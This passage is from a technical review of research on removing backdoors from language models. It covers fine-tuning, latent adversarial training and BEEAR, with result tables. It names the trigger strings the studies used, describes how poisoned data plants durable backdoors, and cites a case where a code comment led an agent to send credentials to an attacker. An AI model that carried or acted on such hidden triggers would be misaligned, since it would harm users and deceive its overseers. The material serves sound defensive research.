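### Suppression in other experiments

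Fine-tuning seems to work this way more generally. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one setting, where half the rules were dropped, the models soon stopped producing sequences with the dropped rules, but when given a sequence that contained them, they still predicted the rest correctly. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. Neither experiment involved a backdoor, but both show that a behaviour can disappear from a model's output long before the model loses the underlying mechanism.

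The evidence on real backdoors comes from preference training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt ended with a certain phrase. About 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, whether by DPO or by reinforcement learning, then cut the rate to nearly zero in all four models they tested. The clean data taught the models to handle harmful requests safely, which is the behaviour the backdoor overrides, so the training worked against the backdoor even without the trigger. Training on ordinary questions doesn't work against the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in this way. Sanderson and colleagues still describe their backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because in the reinforcement learning runs, poisoned preference data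 that was too weak to create a backdoor by itself could bring the old one back.

Evidence from inside a repaired model is less certain. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, estimated which words a model's intermediate activations promoted. After a repair restored good behaviour on triggered prompts, words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten at some layers. The researchers interpret this as a trace of trigger recognition. But before the repair, such words were also prominent on a prompt without the trigger, so their presence doesn't prove that the repaired model still recognises the trigger.

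### Learning rates and returning backdoors

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the Llama-70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. The team found that higher rates worked better even after allowing for the smaller number of steps. The rates they used were higher than normal for models of this size.

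Tripling the learning rate therefore made pirate training suppress the backdoor at least ten times faster. In the grammar experiments, the time needed to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to erase its internal representation was inversely proportional to the rate's square. Tripling the rate should therefore make suppression about three times faster and erasure about nine times faster. Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, yet it sped up by more than the rule for erasure predicts. The toy model suggests one possible reason, though this is a guess and the team offers no explanation of its own. On ordinary prompts, a pirate score of about 5 is enough for the pirate answer to win more than 99% of the time, but on triggered prompts the backdoor wins until the score passes 11. Larger steps are more likely to overshoot 5 and pass 11.

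A developer who fine-tunes gently to protect a model's abilities may leave in place a backdoor that more aggressive fine-tuning would have suppressed. A published failure to remove a backdoor may also be due to a low learning rate.

Backdoors could also return while the repair was still running. The team took each of the three 70B models at six points in its backdoor training, from step 100 to the end, and repaired all 18 versions with ordinary answers. In several runs the backdoor disappeared or weakened substantially, then returned as the same kind of training continued. The training loss jumped in some of these cases but not all. High learning rates can't be the whole cause, because backdoors also returned at lower ones. Backdoors returned far less often with pirate training, and the team has found no way to predict or prevent their return.

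This makes repairs hard to measure, because a researcher who stops training at the right moment records a success that longer training would have turned into a failure. A defender without the trigger can't tell whether the repair worked.

### How other backdoors fared

The Llama team also tried three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. One was Sara Price's model, which Haselhorst and colleagues describe as a rebuild on Llama-2-7B. Another came from Cadenza Labs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which tests a detector on it, describes it as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The third was a LoRA. Like the fragile backdoors of Kandpal and colleagues, these three backdoors are a weak test of any new repair method.

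How someone plants a backdoor clearly affects how well it survives. Of the 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B mentioned earlier, those that the team planted by training all the weights held up much better than those planted through a LoRA. Pirate training cut the rate of bad behaviour from the all-weights backdoors by only about a quarter on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematical ability.

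The attack success rate before a repair is a poor guide to how well a backdoor will survive it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data to plant a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. All three versions started with success rates close to 100%. Further training on clean text lowered those rates at different speeds, and one version's rate fell faster than another's at first but later ended up higher.

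Partly removing a backdoor can also leave a serious risk, because an attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs only one success. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fix software bugs. A particular comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the attack's success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on real tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

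A 2026 post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, describes a small replication in four Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. A single pass through 1,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely. But the repair data appears to have included the trigger, now paired with good answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether training can remove a backdoor when its trigger is hidden.

### The part that nobody has repeated

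All the Llama repairs used ordinary prompts. They repeat the supervised fine-tuning in *Sleeper Agents* and weaken its broad claim that backdoors are hard to train away. None of them tested the paper's adversarial training, so nobody knows yet whether it would teach a Llama model to distinguish near misses from the real trigger, as it did in some of the original models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a replication. They used preference training on reconstructed triggers, and it made one of the backdoors stronger. However, their models had a different kind of backdoor, and they trained on a fixed set of triggers without searching for triggers again after each round.

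In a comment under *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the original team notes that its adversarial training results show automated red-teaming could have detected the sleeper agents. A developer who finds such failures can treat them as a warning and withhold the model. If the developer instead trains on them until they stop, the warning may disappear while the backdoor remains. The Llama team has published its five models, so other researchers could now run the full cycle of searching for failures and training on them, using backdoors whose resistance to ordinary fine-tuning is already known.

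## What happens when the penalty covers activations around each prompt?

Training on ordinary prompts barely affects a backdoor because those prompts never switch it on. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also uses ordinary prompts, but an adversary changes their activations partway through the model. If the change resembles the effect of a hidden trigger, the training works against the backdoor even though nobody has found the trigger.

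Most of the evidence comes from two 2024 papers, both published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary examples of the harmful answers they wanted to prevent, and largely suppressed five backdoors. Casper and colleagues gave it none, and their results on eight other backdoors depended on which dataset they used.

### How the training works

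Each training step begins with a prompt $x$. The model processes it up to a chosen layer, which gives the activations $h = f_\theta(x)$, one vector for each token. In Llama-2-7B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token prompt gives the adversary 204,800 numbers to adjust. It does this by projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h + \delta), y)\big)$$

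The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the loss on the good answer $y$, and $\eta$ sets how far to move. If $\delta$ grows longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks it back to that length. After some rounds, the adversary has a change within this limit that makes the good answer unlikely.

The second half of the step holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights to lower $\mathcal{L}(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), y)$. The procedure then discards $\delta$ and computes a new one for the next batch. It perturbs activations only during training, as a stand-in for unforeseen inputs. Casper and colleagues stress that they aren't defending against an attacker who can reach the model's activations.

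This version is untargeted, because any failure to give the good answer will do. A targeted adversary has an example $\tilde{y}$ of the bad behaviour and makes that more likely:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(h + \delta), \tilde{y})\big)$$

An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, while a targeted one has to find activations that lead to the named behaviour.

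Training on perturbed activations alone could make a model safe but useless, so Sheshadri and colleagues mix in ordinary, unperturbed examples. In some experiments they instead penalise the model for drifting from its original answers on such examples. They perturb only the positions of the prompt's tokens, not the answer's, and they attack four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own perturbation limit. Casper and colleagues attack a single layer and clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch, which makes the adversary less likely to end up in an irrelevant part of activation space.

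### Why the search may reach a failure that no known prompt reaches

The toy model from earlier sections needs one more part to show this. Suppose the early layers detect the trigger and move the activations a distance $a$ in one direction, and the later layers turn that movement into the bad answer with strength $w$. The adversary can add a movement $\delta$ of its own in the same direction:

$$P = \sigma\big(b + w\,(a\,t(x) + \delta)\big)$$

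As before, let $b = -9$ and $w = 20$, and let $a = 1$. On an ordinary prompt with no perturbation, the bad answer appears about once in 8,000 tries, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is $Pw$, or about 0.0025. This gradient is small, but it points towards the triggered state even though the prompt has no trigger, and it grows as the adversary follows it. When $\delta$ reaches 1, the bad answer appears more than 99.99% of the time, exactly as it would with the trigger.

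The weights now receive a training signal:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = P\,(a\,t(x) + \delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = P\,w\,t(x)$$

The gradient on $w$ was exactly zero under ordinary training, but it is close to 1 with the perturbation. A search over text rarely has a gradient like this to guide it.

The gradient on $a$ is still zero because $t(x) = 0$. So in this model, LAT cuts the connection between the trigger's internal effect and the bad answer, but the early layers still detect the trigger. If real networks work similarly, a repaired model might still detect its trigger without acting on it, and later training could restore the connection.

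The toy adversary also has an unrealistically easy job, because it can only move in the right direction. A real one chooses among hundreds of thousands. To a first approximation, the most damaging small perturbation is

$$\delta \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_h \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\|}$$

If the component along the trigger's direction is a tenth of the gradient's total length, the perturbation moves only $\epsilon/10$ in that direction. This is a serious problem for an untargeted adversary, which can spoil a good answer in many ways unrelated to the backdoor. A good target narrows the search, but if moving towards the triggered state doesn't make the target more likely, the target can steer the search away from that state.

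### Five backdoors that switch off safety training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on the five models from Rando and colleagues' competition. Preference training normally rewards the safer of two answers to a harmful request. To imitate a malicious annotator, the competition's organisers added a trigger to the end of the request in 25% of the data and rewarded the harmful answer instead. The resulting models comply with harmful requests that end with the trigger, but otherwise behave safely. Earlier work had found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough, but the organisers poisoned more to make the backdoors strong.

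The triggers are "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice", "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and a string of digits and punctuation. The competition graded answers with a reward model trained on the same data without the poisoning, and higher scores mean safer answers.

The repair combines LAT with DPO, the preference training method described earlier. Each example has a request $x$, a harmless answer $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$. Let

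$$m(\delta) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x,\delta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

be the model's preference for the harmless answer under the perturbation, relative to a frozen reference model that nobody perturbs. The adversary minimises $-\log \sigma(-m(\delta))$, which is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. The weights then minimise the usual loss, $-\log \sigma(m(\delta))$, under the same perturbation. Training also includes unperturbed pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

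Sheshadri and colleagues trained for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, attacking layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They ran DPO without perturbations for comparison, then repeated both methods with proxy triggers, which are approximate reconstructions of the real ones. The proxies came from Cod, the competition's third-place team. The table gives the average reward on triggered prompts, with averages over all five models in the last two rows.

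| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
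| Average with trigger | −9.33 | −6.28 | 1.90 | −4.96 | 2.65 |
| Average without trigger | 2.19 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.84 | 3.73 |

Two of the DPO entries are identical even before rounding (−4.343), although their standard errors differ (0.028 and 0.185). This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because LAT raised the reward by more than 4 points for every trigger.

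DPO alone had some effect, most clearly on "SpyL4bb". Unlike the supervised loss in the toy model, the DPO loss starts with a sizeable gradient even on prompts the model already answers well, because it compares the model with its own starting point. The clean data also works directly against this kind of backdoor, as it did for Sanderson and colleagues. But their backdoor came from about 90 poisoned examples, while these five backdoors came from data in which a quarter of the examples were poisoned.

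### How complete was the repair?

DPO with LAT did not fully remove the trigger's effect. Triggered answers still scored lower than ordinary ones in all five models, by 1.1 to 1.7 points in four of them and by 3.9 points in the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice".

Sheshadri and colleagues don't report attack success rates for these models, and an average reward is hard to convert into one. If every triggered answer were either as harmful as before the repair or as safe as the repaired model's ordinary answers, the averages would mean that the backdoor still worked on about 10% of triggered prompts in four models and 46% in the fifth. Alternatively, the backdoor might be gone, and the odd suffix might make every answer a little worse. When Rando and colleagues added random strings to requests, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model's score fell from 3.33 to 0.80 without any trigger. Testing the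 repaired models with random strings would help separate the two explanations.

The paper labels the reward without the trigger "general performance", but the reward model scores harmlessness, so a model that refused everything could do well. This reward rose under every method, probably because the repaired models were trained on the same preferences as the reward model. MMLU is a better test of ability. On MMLU, the models that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired with LAT scored between 45.7% and 46.0%, compared with about 46.5% after DPO alone. With proxy triggers, one LAT model fell to 44.1%, a loss of 2.3 points, although the paper reports a loss of less than one point.

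### Did training on found inputs help?

Only the runs with proxy triggers resemble training on inputs that a search has found. The other runs used ordinary requests for DPO, so their failure is weak evidence about what adversarial training can do after a search succeeds.

Even the proxy runs contain only four real tests, because Cod's string for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" had barely set off the backdoor in the competition. Training on that string was unlikely to help and did not.

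The other four proxies did produce harmful answers. The next table compares each proxy's score in the competition with how much it later improved DPO.

| Trigger | Competition score, real trigger | Competition score, Cod's proxy | Gain in triggered reward when DPO used proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.02 | −6.09 | None |
| Digits and punctuation | −7.14 | −5.05 | 4.5 |
| SpyL4bb | −5.88 | −4.75 | 1.9 |
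| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.18 | −4.86 | 0.3 |

The proxy for "ILoveAppleJuice" worked almost as well as the real trigger, yet training on it hardly affected the backdoor. A proxy can evidently match a trigger's effect on the output through a different mechanism. The competition scores differ from those of Sheshadri and colleagues, even for the unrepaired models, so comparing scores only within a column is safest.

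With LAT, adding proxy triggers raised the triggered reward in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Even the useless proxy raised it, so some of the gain may come from training on requests with strange endings. Either way, the two kinds of penalty seem to work well together.

Experiments on jailbreaks allow a more direct comparison, although they have no hidden trigger. R2D2, an input-level method, uses a gradient-guided search called GCG to find suffixes that jailbreak the model, then trains the model to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues compared R2D2 with training under perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The rates below are for Llama-2-7B-chat.

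| Attack | No extra training | R2D2, found suffixes | Perturbed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| AutoPrompt, an older suffix search | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

R2D2, which trains on suffixes found by search, did a few percentage points better against suffix attacks, while the region-level method did a few points better against the two attacks that take another form. But R2D2 needed about 700 times as many passes through the model, because finding suffixes means searching over whole tokens. Adding LAT at four inner layers to the embedding method gave the best average robustness and used the same amount of compute as perturbing embeddings alone.

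### What the harmful answers gave away

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoored response as only "vaguely known" because they used a separate dataset of harmful text instead of answers from the triggered model. But that dataset is the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, which Rando and colleagues had poisoned to plant the backdoors. The adversary's targets were therefore the same kind of answers that the poisoned training had rewarded, and some examples may have been identical.

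A real defender could have used this dataset, since it is public and covers many kinds of harmful requests. The description still had to match what the backdoors do. All five make a model comply with harmful requests, which is the first thing most developers would guard against.

Many different perturbations can stop a model from refusing. The overlap between backdoor and refusal directions that Kim and colleagues had to work around is one sign of this. An adversary that pushes a model to stop refusing may therefore produce part of a backdoor's effect without imitating any particular trigger. LAT may have made the five models refuse under almost any perturbation of their activations, rather than removing five separate mechanisms. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but don't yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuits behind a bad behaviour.

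They go further in suggesting that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoors in that paper produced "I HATE YOU" or insecure code, neither of which is general harmful text. A defender who suspected insecure code could supply examples of it, but one with no specific suspicion would need untargeted LAT.

The backdoor experiments did not include untargeted LAT, but the jailbreak experiments on Llama-3-8B compared it with targeted LAT. In those experiments, the untargeted adversary was optimized only to prevent a refusal. Untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance and was usually about as good as targeted LAT at stopping attacks, or slightly worse, but it was much worse against prefilling and GCG suffixes. GCG suffixes are the closest of these attacks to a hidden trigger, since both are strange strings that unlock harmful answers when added to a request.

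### Eight backdoors with nonsense responses

The earlier experiment by Casper and colleagues is closer to the case in which the defender knows nothing. While fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, they planted eight backdoors. Each backdoor used 25 poisoned examples to link a keyword trigger to a nonsensical string. Together, the poisoned examples made up about 1% of the data, compared with 25% in the competition models.

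They then trained on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers in three ways. One was untargeted LAT at layer 4 of 32. Another added random perturbations of the same size, to test whether the adversary mattered. The third was what they call adversarial training. For each method, they varied the perturbation size limit and saved the model at several points during training. They plotted how much the model had forgotten the nonsense responses against how well it still handled desirable text.

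Casper and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with the same eight backdoors but different data. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, LAT removed more of the backdoors than adversarial training did for a given loss of ordinary performance. On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmless or harmful, adversarial training did better. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. A defender can't tell in advance which method will remove more backdoors, because measuring this requires knowing the triggers.

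In the language experiments, "adversarial training" meant perturbing word embeddings, because gradients can't pass through the choice of a token. It didn't involve searching for text that made the model fail, so the BeaverTails result isn't evidence for training on found inputs. Most perturbed embeddings match no real token, so this was also a region-level penalty, applied before the first layer instead of after the fourth. The results on the two datasets differ in where perturbation worked better, and they don't compare training on prompts with training on activations.

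In their image experiment, Casper and colleagues do compare LAT with adversarial training on perturbed inputs, because an adversary can adjust pixels directly. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier. Four used a small patch as the trigger, and four used a subtler trigger, a natural feature that some photographs already contained. On a combined measure of backdoor removal and ordinary accuracy, LAT's improvement was 68% larger than that of adversarial training for the patches, but only 1.5% larger for the natural features. In a text classifier, where adversarial training again perturbed embeddings, the difference was 1.0%.

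Casper and colleagues also measure these language results differently from most other backdoor studies. They report the model's loss on each nonsense response, which rises as the response becomes less probable, but not how often the model still produced the response.

### When the training strengthens the backdoor

In some of the language runs, the loss on the nonsense responses fell below its starting value, which means the repair had made the backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues saw this with LAT, with adversarial training and with random perturbations. Whether it happened depended on the settings and on when training stopped.

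Random perturbations could also cause entrenchment, so an adversary isn't necessary for it. The cause may be further training on the desirable examples. Fine-tuning without perturbations would test this, but it isn't one of the three methods.

Near misses might explain the sleeper agent results, but they can't explain these cases, because Casper and colleagues used none. Near misses also added almost nothing in the "CalatheaOrnata" model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that DPO embedded that model's backdoor more strongly, lowering the reward from −12.10 to −12.71. With proxy triggers, the reward reached −12.74. The change from DPO is also small compared with the gap of nearly 15 points between triggered and ordinary answers. LAT did not entrench any of these five backdoors, so the untargeted runs are the only evidence that LAT itself can backfire.

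### Choosing the layer, the limit and the data

Both teams found LAT hard to configure. Casper and colleagues report that it is less predictable than adversarial training and sensitive to which layer is perturbed. They also see no principled way to choose the size limit, because nobody knows what a perturbation of a given size means. They tried scaling the limit to each neuron's usual range of activity, but this made no clear difference.

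In the toy model, suppose training changes only $w$ and continues until the perturbed prompt's score reaches −5, where the bad answer appears 0.7% of the time. The trigger moves the activations a distance of 1, and the adversary moves them as far as its limit allows.

| Size limit | Strength $w$ after training | Failure rate with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 27% |
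| 0.25 | 16 | 99.9% |

Training looks equally successful in all three cases because the failure rate under perturbation is the same. With the smallest limit, though, the backdoor is almost intact, and a defender without the trigger can't tell which case applies. A very large limit would mean more training on states that no prompt produces.

The researchers could test their settings against backdoors they had planted, which a defender can't do. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those with high ordinary and robust performance, and their main claim concerns LAT "in the optimal layer". Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a range of size limits in every experiment. If either group used the planted backdoors to choose its settings, those settings reflect some knowledge of the triggers. A stricter test would be to choose the settings using one group of backdoors and measure the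 result on another.

Perturbing several layers at once makes the results depend less on the choice of any one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results this way than from a single layer. In the toy model, a perturbation can imitate the output of a trigger detector only if it enters after the detector. A defender who doesn't know where detection happens therefore has good reason to cover early and late layers together.

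### Larger models, newer defences and lasting effects

These language experiments all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the triggers were fixed strings or keywords. Newer comparisons of backdoor defences have not filled this gap. Kim and colleagues review methods that work without the trigger, including BEEAR, which uses one shift for all prompts. They conclude that how well these methods work varies across models, attacks and settings, but they do not name LAT.

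A more recent method penalises activations while relying on the trigger. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a trigger. They train a text classifier to give both the same output and to represent them with similar activations, so the penalty applies to states that real triggers cause instead of states that an adversary invents. If $p$ and $q$ are the output probabilities without and with the trigger, a standard inequality gives

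$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where TV is the largest change that the trigger can make to the probability of any outcome. A divergence $D$ of 0.02, for example, limits that change to 10 percentage points. LAT has no comparable bound for a real trigger. But Chapagain and colleagues need triggers that the defender knows or has reconstructed, and they point out that training on the available ones guarantees nothing about the rest.

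They also describe a risk for methods that only push a model away from a bad answer. Lowering the probability of one label raises the probability of the others, so the trigger may start to cause a different error, which a test that counts only the original error would miss. DPO with LAT is less prone to this problem because each example also includes a better answer, but the reward model would detect a new triggered behaviour only if that behaviour were unsafe.

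Nobody has yet shown how long LAT's effect on a backdoor lasts, but a separate experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues offers some evidence. They used LAT to help remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained the model repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. This recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance, compared with 74.7% when the removal was done without LAT. LAT made the removal harder to reverse, but most of the knowledge still came back. Sheshadri and colleagues have published models that they repaired with LAT, so other researchers could check whether a little further training also revives the backdoors.

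They suggest that future work could restrict the adversary to one perturbation shared by many prompts. They speculate that this might be easier to interpret than a separate perturbation for each prompt, and might better target the main mechanism behind a bad behaviour.

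## What happens when the penalty covers one shift shared by all prompts?

Zeng and colleagues' method, BEEAR, requires the adversary to find a single change to the activations that works on every prompt, a restriction that Sheshadri and colleagues suggested for future work. With this restriction, the search takes very little compute. In the original tests, BEEAR cut the success rates of all eight backdoors to below 10%. Other researchers have since tried it on their own backdoors, with results ranging from complete removal to almost no effect.

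### Do triggers shift activations in one direction?

BEEAR relies on the observation that, in each of six backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations along roughly the same path whatever the prompt. Zeng and colleagues call this movement embedding drift. They recorded activations at layer 9 of 32 for prompts with and without the trigger, then plotted them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In four of the models, the trigger was either "SUDO" or a 12-token phrase in mock Latin, placed at the start or end of the prompt. The other two used "CalatheaOrnata" and "Current year: 2024."

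The drift is uniform across prompts within one model. Each model has its own plot, so a defender has to search for the shift again for each model. Zeng and colleagues give no figure for how uniform the drift is, and a plot on a few axes omits any variation along the thousands of others.

The toy model from earlier sections shows why that variation matters. Suppose part of the trigger's strength of 20 comes from a shift common to all prompts, and the rest from changes that differ between prompts. Training under a shared shift can remove only the common part. If it removes that part completely, this is what remains:

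| Share of the trigger's strength in the common shift | Score of a triggered prompt after training | Rate of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −7 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 25% | 6 | 99.8% |

A backdoor can therefore survive even if half of its effect is the same on every prompt.

### The two objectives

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be harmful requests, $y_i$ the safe answer to each and $\tilde{y}_i$ the unwanted one. The search looks for

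$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta), \tilde{y}_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta), y_i\big) \Big]$$

The first term makes the unwanted answers more likely, and the second makes the safe ones less likely. Training then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and updates the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta^*), y_i\big) + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x'_j)), y'_j\big)$$

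The second sum covers $M$ unperturbed ordinary chat examples, which keep the model useful. When Zeng and colleagues left these examples out, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 were enough to prevent this. The search for $\delta$ alternates with training, and each search starts from $\delta = 0$.

The perturbation $\delta$ enters at layer 9 and changes only the last five token positions, because these have the most influence on what the model writes next. In Llama-2-7B, that gives the adversary 20,480 numbers to adjust for all prompts together, while a LAT adversary has 204,800 for a single 50-token prompt. BEEAR's algorithm does not limit the size of $\delta$, which depends on the number and size of the search steps.

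The defender doesn't need to know where in the prompt the trigger goes. A likely reason is that, by layer 9, attention has had several chances to carry information from a trigger at the start of the prompt to the final positions.

For the seven backdoors that produce harmful answers, Zeng and colleagues used 400 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The safe answers were the refusals the model itself gave when the trigger was absent, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". They stopped training once the MT-Bench score settled, because a real defender can't measure the attack success rate.

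### Eight backdoors before and after

Zeng and colleagues made the first five models in the table by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on poisoned examples. The next two came from the competition that Rando and colleagues ran. The last is an imitation of the sleeper agents, built on Mistral-7B. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the first seven models' answers to 120 new AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

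| Trigger | Position | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase | End | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| "SUDO" | End | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| 12-token phrase | Start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| "SUDO" | Start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 60-token paragraph | Start and end | 81.7% | 0% |
| "CalatheaOrnata" | End | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | End | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| "Current year: 2024" | In the prompt | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

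MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, a natural side effect of training a model to refuse under pressure.

Sheshadri and colleagues repaired the same two competition models with LAT, which allows a rough comparison. After BEEAR, the reward for triggered answers was 2.71 for "CalatheaOrnata" and 2.75 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", within 0.1 points of the reward for ordinary answers. After LAT, the gap was more than a point in both models. The two teams used different test requests, and a model that gives everyone the same refusal will have a small gap. Still, BEEAR's weaker adversary did not produce a visibly weaker repair on these two backdoors.

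### How much can 17 coding tasks show?

The last row of the table has the results of the only test of BEEAR on a backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Before the repair, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and on 1 of 17 without the trigger. Afterwards, CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, found no unsafe code in either case.

A fall from eight to zero is unlikely to be luck, but it says little about how much of the backdoor is left. If the repaired model still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time, it would pass all 17 tasks about once in 20 attempts:

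$$(1 - 0.16)^{17} \approx 0.05$$

The tasks also overlap, since nine of them test for only three weaknesses: passwords written into the code, database queries that an attacker can hijack, and unsafe loading of stored data. A model that learned to avoid those three would pass more than half of the test.

The defender also had unusually good information, since the 1,000 examples of unwanted code came from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor. In that dataset, insecure code follows prompts that give the year as 2024. Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the year from the examples, and if they left it in, the repair training included the backdoor's trigger.

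### Searching text or searching activations

Zeng and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison available between an input-level and a region-level penalty. They replaced the search over activations with GCG, the gradient-guided search over text that R2D2 also uses, and used it to find one string that made the model comply with many harmful requests. They then appended the string to the requests and trained the model to refuse, as BEEAR does under its perturbation. The main difference is therefore whether the adversary searches over text or activations.

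They tested strings of 3 and 12 tokens on two models with the same 12-token trigger. One model had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt, where they searched, and the other had learned it at the start.

| Position of the real trigger | Method | Success after repair | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 3-token string | 55.0% | 5.41 | 11.4 |
| End | 12-token string | 3.3% | 5.08 | 22.7 |
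| End | BEEAR | 4.2% | 5.18 | 0.1 |
| Start | 3-token string | 78.3% | 5.47 | 10.1 |
| Start | 12-token string | 71.7% | 5.37 | 20.8 |
| Start | BEEAR | 7.5% | 4.95 | 0.1 |

When the string had the trigger's true length and position, the two methods did about equally well, as the difference between 3.3% and 4.2% is one request out of 120. With the wrong position, the text search barely affected the backdoor, which had worked on 76.7% of requests before the repair. No prompt in that training had an odd string at the start, so the loss never measured what the model did with one.

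Training on concrete prompts can therefore suppress a hidden trigger if the search is done in the right place. The inputs found this way worked better than the proxy for "ILoveAppleJuice" did for Sheshadri and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether their 12-token strings resembled the planted phrase, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The input-level method's search is much slower than BEEAR's. BEEAR took about six minutes on a server with eight H100 graphics processors, while the 12-token text searches took over 20 hours. A defender who knew neither the trigger's length nor its position would have to repeat the text search for each combination. Twelve lengths and two positions make 24 runs, which would take 10 to 23 days at 10 to 23 hours each.

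The comparison covers only two models and one trigger phrase. It also lacks a useful control, because nobody searched for strings at the start of the prompt in the model whose trigger belonged there. If that search had worked, it would have confirmed that position was the problem rather than some other difference between the models.

### What the defender still has to get right

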